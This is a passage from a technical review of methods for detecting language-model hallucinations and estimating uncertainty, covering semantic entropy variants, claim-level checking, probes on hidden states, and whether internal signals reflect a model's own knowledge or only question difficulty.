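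All of these scores, like semantic entropy, describe the question. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score a single answer instead. Their formula is not an entropy but a weighted average of how close the answer $y_*$ is to $M$ different reference answers:

$$SD(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y_i \mid x)\,k(y_*, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y_i \mid x)}$$

The closeness $k$ is 1 if the two answers mean the same thing, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other, with intermediate values allowed. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more confidence. In the second Paris example, "Paris" scores 0.9, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" both agree with it and "London" contradicts it. "London" scores 0.1, whereas semantic entropy is 0.33 whichever answer the model gives.

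The weights come from the model's token probabilities, so each distinct answer needs to appear only once. Instead of sampling at random, Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore use diverse beam search, which looks for several probable answers that differ from one another. The drawback is that the method, in this form, needs access to token probabilities.

Qiu and Miikkulainen derive $k$ from an imagined space in which each answer is a point at a distance of ½ from the centre, and contradictory answers lie exactly opposite each other. Such a space can't hold three answers that all contradict one another. If Rome and London both lie opposite Paris, they are the same point, even though they contradict each other. Their method compares the answers with an entailment model instead of building the space, which avoids this problem but leaves the geometry as little more than a motivation for the formula.

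*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the idea to the candidates for the next token instead of to whole sampled answers. It computes a von Neumann entropy over these candidates that takes into account how their meanings relate. It aims to separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from harmless variety in what the model could write. Semantic entropy removes only variety in wording, so if a question has several correct answers, their differences still raise the score.

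All of these methods still rely on judging how similar two texts are, using tools built for ordinary sentences. Nguyen and colleagues note that mathematical expressions and code would need their own similarity function. Naive entropy failed on these kinds of text in 2022. Two programs that solve the same problem in different ways are equivalent for this purpose, but an entailment model trained on pairs of English sentences cannot reliably recognise that.

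## Semantic entropy for longer answers and at lower cost

The tests of semantic entropy so far used answers of a sentence or less, each making a single point. People often want longer answers, and a paragraph may contain ten statements of which two are false. One score for the whole paragraph wouldn't show which two. The method also takes a lot of computation, even for short questions, because the model has to write ten extra answers.

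### Splitting a paragraph into claims

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy doesn't work for paragraphs when it is computed by having the model write each sentence several times from the same preceding text. In a biography, the new versions of a sentence often covered different subjects, such as the person's family in one and their profession in another. The entropy is then high even if the model knows both facts, because the order in which it mentions them varies.

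They therefore hold the subject fixed by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It writes three at a time, in two runs, because a single run sometimes missed obvious parts of a claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the paragraph up to that point.
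4. The program adds the original claim to the three answers, groups these four items by meaning and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The instructions for writing questions rule out yes-or-no questions and any question that gives away facts from the claim. Farquhar and colleagues say writing the questions causes most of the procedure's errors, because the questions don't always target the claim well. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so they added a rule for it that assigns the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

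With four items, the entropy can take only five values:

| How the claim and three answers divide | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| all four agree | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.04 |
| all four differ | 1.39 |

Suppose the claim is that a woman was born in Leeds, and the model answers a question about her birthplace with "Leeds", "Leeds" and "York". The entropy of the claim and the three answers together is 0.56. If the model answers "York" all three times, the entropy is also 0.56, although every answer contradicts the claim. Including the claim does help, since the entropy of the three "York" answers alone would be 0. But the score depends only on how the four items divide into groups, not on which group contains the claim.

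### The biography test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total. They checked each claim by hand and found 45 wrong. They call this dataset FactualBio.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with two ways of asking GPT-4 directly. In the simpler one, they gave GPT-4 the claim and the text before it and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was the version of P(True) that lists brainstormed ideas, which here were the sampled answers to a question made from the claim. Because they did not have token probabilities from GPT-4, they asked for each verdict ten times and used the share of "yes" replies instead.

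Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either baseline. The researchers also measured the accuracy of the claims that remained after a system discarded the most doubtful ones. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system kept more than 80% of the claims, and P(True) was slightly better when it kept fewer. These results are encouraging, but the test covered one model and only 45 errors, and errors within the same biography may be related.

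### Checking claims against whole passages

Later researchers changed how the method uses the questions. One strategy in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) deals with the Leeds and York problem. The model answers a question made from the claim, and if its answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets an infinite uncertainty score. Otherwise the score is the uncertainty of the new answer. *IUQ* (2026) questions the model without the surrounding text, so that the answers depend less on what the model has already written.

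Other methods don't use questions at all. They sample several complete new passages and check whether each one supports the claim. For a claim $s$ and $m$ new passages $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

where $p_e(y_j, s)$ is the probability, according to an entailment model, that passage $y_j$ entails the claim. A claim that nearly every passage supports scores close to 1.

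Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared the two approaches on five models. They asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 scientific and geographical topics, and sampled ten extra passages for each. The table gives the AUROC of the best variant of each approach:

| Model | Passages, biographies | Questions, biographies | Passages, science and geography | Questions, science and geography |
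|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.578 |

Checking against passages was better in every case. The question-based scores were also worse than the models' stated confidence in each claim.

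Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model can give different correct answers, which raises the entropy. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but reveals the answer. The problem is worse for very small claims. Bouchard and colleagues split the text more finely than Farquhar and colleagues did and asked one question per claim instead of six, so their result doesn't show that the 2024 procedure would have done equally badly.

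It is a little surprising that whole passages work well, since a new passage may leave out a true fact because it covers something else, and an entailment score penalises such omissions. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a score that penalises only contradictions, and it did worse for all five models on both sets of topics. This suggests that omissions are informative, because facts that a model mentions repeatedly are more likely to be true.

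The passage method also requires less work. With about 25 claims per response, one question per claim and six answers per question, the question-based method needs about 150 short answers. The passage method needs ten new passages and about 250 entailment checks, and Bouchard and colleagues found little gain beyond five passages. About 72% of all claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, compared with about 90% of the higher-scoring half.

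Passage checking works less well for mathematics. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether other samples supported a sentence from a biography or a whole solution to a competition problem. It measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random score is roughly the share of examples in the class being detected. With GPT-4o as the judge, the area was 0.75 for accurate biography sentences, which made up 27% of the sentences, and 0.31 for correct mathematical solutions, which made up 14% of the solutions. The area for detecting wrong solutions was 0.95, but a random score would get about 0.86 because 86% of the solutions were wrong or contained errors.

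### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

Sampling methods can only check a text after the model has written it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues instead trained probes that score every token as the model produces it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). The probes target made-up entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity corresponds to particular tokens, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

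To get labels, they had models write long, detailed answers, and then Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked whether it found support. The basic probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each token. Each label covers a whole entity, but the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits might be wrong. The training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

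On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training a small add-on to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, the basic probe had an AUROC of 0.87, the probe with the add-on 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.60.

Unlike semantic entropy, these probes need labels, and the labels contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same process labelled the test answers, so part of the probes' advantage could come from learning to imitate that process. The probes can also miss sentences that combine real people and places in a false way, since no single entity is invented. The best probe found only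 about 70% of the invented entities when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the genuine ones.

### Counting the cost

For one short question, semantic entropy takes ten sampled answers in addition to the one the user sees. Grouping them takes 18 one-way entailment checks if all ten agree and 90 if they all differ. A small entailment model can do these checks with little computing, but a large chat model needs much more.

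The biography procedure requires 18 answers and up to 72 entailment checks for each claim. FactualBio's 150 claims therefore require 2,700 answers, or nearly 130 for each short biography. *SeSE* (2025), which used the procedure as a baseline, notes its extra assumptions and complexity as well as the computation it requires.

Sampling fewer answers reduces both the generation and the checking. Six answers need at most 30 one-way checks, compared with 90 for ten. However, the ordinary entropy estimate is unreliable with few answers. If only two are sampled and they match, the discrete entropy is 0, even though a third might well differ.

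Ciosek and colleagues deal with this by treating the probability of each meaning as unknown and using Bayesian statistics to estimate it. They start from a prior, which describes what the probabilities might be before any sampling, and update it with each answer. Suppose a question has $K$ possible meanings, and $c_j$ of the $N$ sampled answers have meaning $j$. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one. With this prior, the expected entropy is

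$$E[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives these estimates:

| Sampled answers | Discrete estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.50 |
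| one | 0 | 0.50 |
| two that agree | 0 | 0.46 |
| two that differ | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ten that agree | 0 | 0.25 |

The Bayesian estimate changes gradually as answers are added, instead of jumping to 0 or 0.69. In this example, though, the first answer leaves the estimate unchanged, because it must have one of two meanings and the prior is the same for both.

Token probabilities supply the missing information. If the model gave its one sampled answer a probability of 0.95, that answer's meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95. With two possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.20. Ciosek and colleagues set a minimum probability in this way for every meaning in the sample. Because the number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, they estimate the likely numbers from 200 other questions.

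The method also shows how uncertain the entropy estimate is. The program can keep sampling until that uncertainty is low enough, so it generates more answers for hard questions than for easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B, using four sets of questions. On average it needed 59% as many samples to match the AUROC of the 2024 method, or about six answers instead of ten. With two samples per question, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of the discrete estimate. With five samples, the gain was at most 0.03. The estimator is therefore most useful when very few answers are sampled. It needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with providers that return only text.

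### Probes that predict semantic entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state. The method needs extra sampled answers only to prepare the probe's training data.

For each training question, they generated a greedy answer and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. This procedure doesn't need reference answers, so in principle any suitable set of questions would work.

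They turned each entropy into a label of "high" or "low". To choose the threshold $\gamma$, they looked for the split that makes the values within each group as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

$H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, and $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.69, 2.16 and 2.30, a threshold between 0.69 and 2.16 gives a total squared error of 0.25, and one between 0.33 and 0.69 gives 1.65, so the first is better. The probe is a logistic regression trained on the resulting high and low labels. Its output is the probability that the entropy is high, not the probability that the answer is wrong.

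Kossen and colleagues tried probes on the hidden state at two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. A probe at the end of the question can flag it without generating an answer, as P(IK) does. Probes at the end of the answer predicted semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse.

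To test whether the probes also predict errors, the researchers compared them with accuracy probes. The two kinds did about equally well on the tasks they were trained on. The average difference ranged from 0.020 AUROC in favour of the accuracy probes to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probes.

On a task that was not in the training data, the semantic entropy probes were better for every model:

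| Model and answer length | Advantage over accuracy probes on new tasks, in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 10.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short answers | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, short answers | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, full sentences | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, full sentences | 2.2 |

Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why semantic entropy probes transfer better to new tasks than accuracy probes. First, semantic entropy depends only on the model, so the model's hidden states may represent it more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world and on noisy grading. Their finding that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness supports this. Second, accuracy probes may learn shortcuts that don't help on other tasks, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly.

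On new tasks, the probes were still less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten answers, and less accurate than naive entropy and P(True), which also used ten extra answers in these tests. The researchers expect that more training data, which takes only computing time to label, would narrow the gap.

They also tested whether the probes respond to what the model can answer or only to the kind of question. They gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage that made the answer easy to find. The passages raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell from around 0.9, although it was trained without passages. Like the 2022 P(IK) experiment with articles, this one did not include passages that looked relevant but lacked the answer.

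A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. On BioASQ, the biomedical question set, probes for Llama 2 7B had very high AUROCs even in the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the yes-or-no questions, which were common only in that set. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, and if every answer is "yes" or "no", the entropy can't exceed 0.69. A probe can therefore predict low entropy by recognising the form of the question. The semantic entropy probes' advantage over accuracy probes on new tasks was also especially large on BioASQ, so that part of the result needs more caution.

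### Scores from the probabilities of one answer

Someone who has token probabilities but no hidden states can use a still simpler score, the negative log-likelihood of the answer, $-\ln P(s \mid x)$. It needs no sampling, entailment model or training. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter argued in 2024 that this score is a good measure of uncertainty when $s$ is the model's most probable answer.

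Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested it on five open models from 2023 and 2024 and three sets of short questions. Its average AUROC was 0.715, compared with 0.618 for semantic entropy. They also proposed their own score, PRO, which uses the $K$ most probable answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$:

$$PRO(x) = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

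The PRO score is never higher than the entropy over exact wordings. In the earlier Paris example (probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, entropy 0.94), PRO gives 0.69 with one answer, which is that answer's negative log-likelihood, and 0.80 with two. PRO averaged 0.739 in the tests, but it chooses from ten generated answers, so it isn't a single-answer method. The researchers also tuned its cut-off for dropping improbable answers on about 100 examples for each combination of model and question set.

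Neither score depends on what the answers mean. "Paris" with probability 0.5 scores 0.69 whether the other 0.5 goes to "Rome" or to "It's Paris". This matters less for very short answers, which have fewer possible wordings. The test may also have been unfavourable to semantic entropy, because the researchers used diverse beam search to get ten differing answers. Semantic entropy is designed for random samples, in which a confident model would mostly repeat itself.

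Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the uncertainty at each token of one answer. At every position they compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. An average over the answer can hide a single very uncertain token, perhaps the one that determines a name or date, so they combine the average $\bar h$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$:

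$$CES = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

The function $\hat F_0(h)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is at most $h$. If an answer's average entropy exceeds the entropy of 70% of the reference tokens and its maximum exceeds that of 95%, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.95} = 0.82$. The reference set can contain only answers marked as correct or all answers, and the two versions worked about equally well.

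Across ten models and eight question sets, the score ranked close to the best of 17 methods, with no statistically significant difference from semantic entropy. For GPT-4o mini, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight sets, for example 0.70 against 0.64 on questions people typed into Google. For Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was higher on five sets and lower on three.

Most of this success seems to come from the token probabilities. Perplexity, which is based on the average surprise per token, had AUROCs within about 0.02 of the new score for both models. Villani and colleagues built the reference set and tested the score on the same 500 answers, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They acknowledge that the score is weaker for answers of fewer than ten tokens and can't detect an error that the model makes with as much confidence as a correct answer.

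Obeso and colleagues found similar results for longer text. On the detailed answers from Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy all had AUROCs of about 0.71, although semantic entropy needed many more generations. At a 10% false-alarm rate, however, semantic entropy found 39% of the invented entities, while the other two each found about 30%. Semantic entropy also did better on competition mathematics with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for token entropy and 0.71 for perplexity. This may be because the model can be confident in every token of a wrong solution but reach different results when it attempts the problem again.

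## Whether internal signals show self-knowledge or question difficulty

A predictor can forecast a model's mistakes without any information about that model. Almost every language model knows the capital of France, but few know the name of an obscure politician's mother, so a predictor that has learned to spot obscure questions will do fairly well for any model. This may explain the trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, where a predictor that saw only the question's text usually beat the probe on the model's own hidden states.

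If a score reflects only question difficulty, a developer could get it from a simple text classifier. The score would also be the same for a model trained on medical journals and one that had never seen them. To show that a signal reflects a particular model's knowledge, researchers have to separate what that model knows from what most models know.

### Difficulty in the hidden states

Hidden states contain information about question difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty ratings of mathematics and programming problems. The probes used the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

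The difficulty ratings for AMC competition mathematics and for programming problems from the contest site Codeforces were based on people's performance, while those for GSM8K were based on how often language models had succeeded. The best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the AMC ratings, 0.81 with Codeforces and only 0.58 with GSM8K. Probes on larger models generally predicted the human-based ratings better, but model size helped much less on GSM8K.

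A P(IK) predictor, which learns from the model's graded answers, can draw on a strong signal of question difficulty, but that signal mostly reflects what people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that difficulty ratings based on language models are noisy because the models' success on mathematics varies so much. GSM8K also contains only school problems, which may leave less variation in difficulty to predict.

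They also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning on mathematics. As its test accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty ratings became more accurate and the probe for model-based ratings became less accurate. The model may have learned to solve problems that the models behind the ratings could not. If so, difficulty for other models is a poor guide to which problems an improving model can solve.

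### Two models with different training data

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", the 2022 paper that introduced P(IK), considered whether the signal reflects a model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data. One had seen a high-quality dataset four times. The other had seen it once, mixed with a larger and lower-quality collection of web text. A separate P(IK) predictor was then trained for each model on that model's own right and wrong answers to trivia questions.

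The two models succeeded and failed on many of the same questions, which reveal little about whose knowledge a predictor is tracking. The useful ones are those that only one model got right. There were 650 of these for A and 826 for B, and the predictors gave them these average scores:

| Questions | Predictor for A | Predictor for B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
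| Answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each predictor gave higher scores to the questions that its own model got right. If the predictors had learned only general question difficulty, their scores in each row would have been about the same. But the differences are only 0.05 to 0.07, and all four averages are below 0.5. Even on the questions that only A could answer, A's predictor gave A less than a 50% chance of knowing the answer on average.

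This result also has an innocent explanation. A's predictor learned from A's record, so it could have picked up from the labels alone that A is weak on, say, sport. It would not need any special information inside A to do that. The researchers therefore trained predictors for both records starting from both models, and measured the AUROC of each combination:

| | Predicting A's record | Predicting B's record |
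|---|---|---|
| Predictor built from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Predictor built from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

If models have special access to their own knowledge, a predictor built from model A should be better than one built from model B at predicting which questions A answers correctly, and the reverse should hold for B. The predictor built from B was better at predicting B, but the two did equally well at predicting A. The results were similar on just the questions where the models differed. The researchers called the findings mixed but encouraging.

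B may represent questions better in general, which would help it on both records and could have cancelled out an advantage that A had on its own record. Or A may have no special access at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same idea with probes on frozen models. They used three chat models of similar size (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), three factual recall datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

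One study trained several probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. One probe used Llama's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the states of Qwen, Gemma and a separate text-embedding model reading the same question. All the probes were trained on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama's answers were right or wrong. The study then repeated the test for Qwen and Gemma. If a model's states contain private information about whether it will answer correctly, meaning information that the other models' states lack, the probe trained on its own states should be the most accurate.

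On the full mathematics test sets, probes on another model's states predicted whether a model would answer correctly as well as probes on its own states did. On the full factual test sets, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage, and Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether Qwen and Llama would answer correctly. This suggests that Gemma simply had better representations of the questions.

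But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, and this agreement can hide private information. Suppose A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40 and both are wrong on 40, so each is right alone on 10. Now suppose a probe uses only B's states and perfectly predicts which questions B will get right. When used to predict A's success, it is correct on 80 questions and has an AUROC of 0.80, so it looks like a good detector of what A knows even though it detects only what B knows.

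The same probe has an AUROC of 0 on the 20 questions where the models differ, because A always fails there when B succeeds. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where the two models differed. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to reverse the other model's signal.

On these questions, the probe on a model's own states beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

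$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The absolute gain in AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03. In one analysis that also included the larger Qwen3 32B, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. This implies AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50. These figures are averages over all the layers tested. At the best layers, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.08, which is still modest.

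In mathematics there was no advantage even on the questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the outside probes were usually better, though the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. The results for facts are also less uniform than "nine out of nine" suggests. When Qwen3 32B was included, the advantage averaged over layers was statistically significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka, where Qwen3 32B had no advantage.

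This test puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because any signal about the other model's success now leads them to the wrong prediction. But that signal can mislead a probe only if it exists, so a gap that arises this way is still evidence that models hold some information about themselves. A second objection is that the questions on which the models disagree are harder. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell more.

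The advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared at about layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth. This fits the idea that it comes from the model looking up a fact as the question passes through the layers. Mathematics has no comparable lookup, and whether a model can solve a problem depends more on the problem's structure, which any model can read.

Models' descriptions of themselves seem just as unspecific. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' answers about themselves were stable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, but described other models about as well as the model that gave them.

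### Familiar names

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from the named entities and nouns in a question. They put only these words into a sentence such as "This text discusses [concept A] and [concept B]" and trained probes on the model's states for that sentence. On the factual datasets, these probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance, but on GSM1K they did no better than chance. For factual questions, much of what a probe detects before the answer could be whether the model recognises what the question is about.

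In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found parts of models that respond to whether the model recognises an entity. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept.

"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested the Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and it excluded the rest. It then looked for features that were active on the last token of the names in one group but not the other.

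Gemma 2 2B has some internal features that respond to entities it knows and others that respond to entities it doesn't. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types tested, and the ones that did so best were in the middle layers.

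To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added the features' directions to the hidden states of the chat version of the model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it normally did. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

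The features came from the base version of the model, which had no training in declining questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, normally fetch facts about a name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name.

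The model may still be unable to report the signal accurately. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly. A different feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature is active on passages about undisclosed or undecided things.

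Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that the model declines by default. A circuit that is active for any question pushes the model to reply that it has too little information, and features for known entities switch that circuit off. Michael Jordan's name switches it off, so the model answers "basketball", but Michael Batkin's name does not, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

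The same thing can happen without any intervention when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not help write. The "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The account is incomplete, because these interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

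Name recognition would explain both halves of the result on disagreements. Which names a model recognises depends on its training data, so recognition is partly specific to each model. But it is mostly shared between models, because famous people appear in every model's training data and obscure ones in almost none. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the fact that the question asks for.

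### Recalling something is not the same as being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned, and only weakly whether its answer is true. In their example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can use this association to say correctly that Obama studied there or wrongly that he was born there. Because both answers rest on the same association, the internal states may look alike.

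One study asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of many people. For each wrong answer, it estimated how much the model had relied on the person's name by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. It called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

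They then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All four signals detected the guesses about unfamiliar people but did far worse on the errors that came from real associations. A measure of agreement among five sampled answers followed the same pattern, scoring 0.84 on the guesses and 0.62 on the associated errors. The probes scored 0.69 on the associated errors, which is clearly above chance. The hidden states therefore contain some further information, but it is much too weak to rely on.

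Popularity did nearly as well as the probes at finding unassociated errors, so the probes may be detecting question difficulty. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, therefore occur mostly with the people users are most likely to ask about.

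The same division limited how well Llama learned to decline questions. Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

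Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for relying heavily on the name, so part of the similarity between these errors and correct answers follows from the definition. They point out that the two were also alike on other measurements, such as the effect of changing the hidden states of the name and of the last token. Their study covered only four kinds of fact about people and two small models.

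These findings are compatible with the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found. Whether a model can recall something about a person is a fact about that model, but a different fact from whether the answer is right.

### The model's own verdict

A probe that reads a finished answer may also draw on the model's own judgement of that answer. Because this judgement is usually right, a probe trained to detect correctness may detect the judgement instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where the two conflict.

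For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, took one that was right and one that was wrong, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept only cases where the model was at least 70% sure either way. This gave four groups:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model was asked for a verdict. A probe that detects correctness should score group B above group C, and one that detects the model's opinion should score group C above group B.

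With $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ as the average hidden states of the groups, the directions for opinion and correctness are

$$W_{\text{opinion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big]$$

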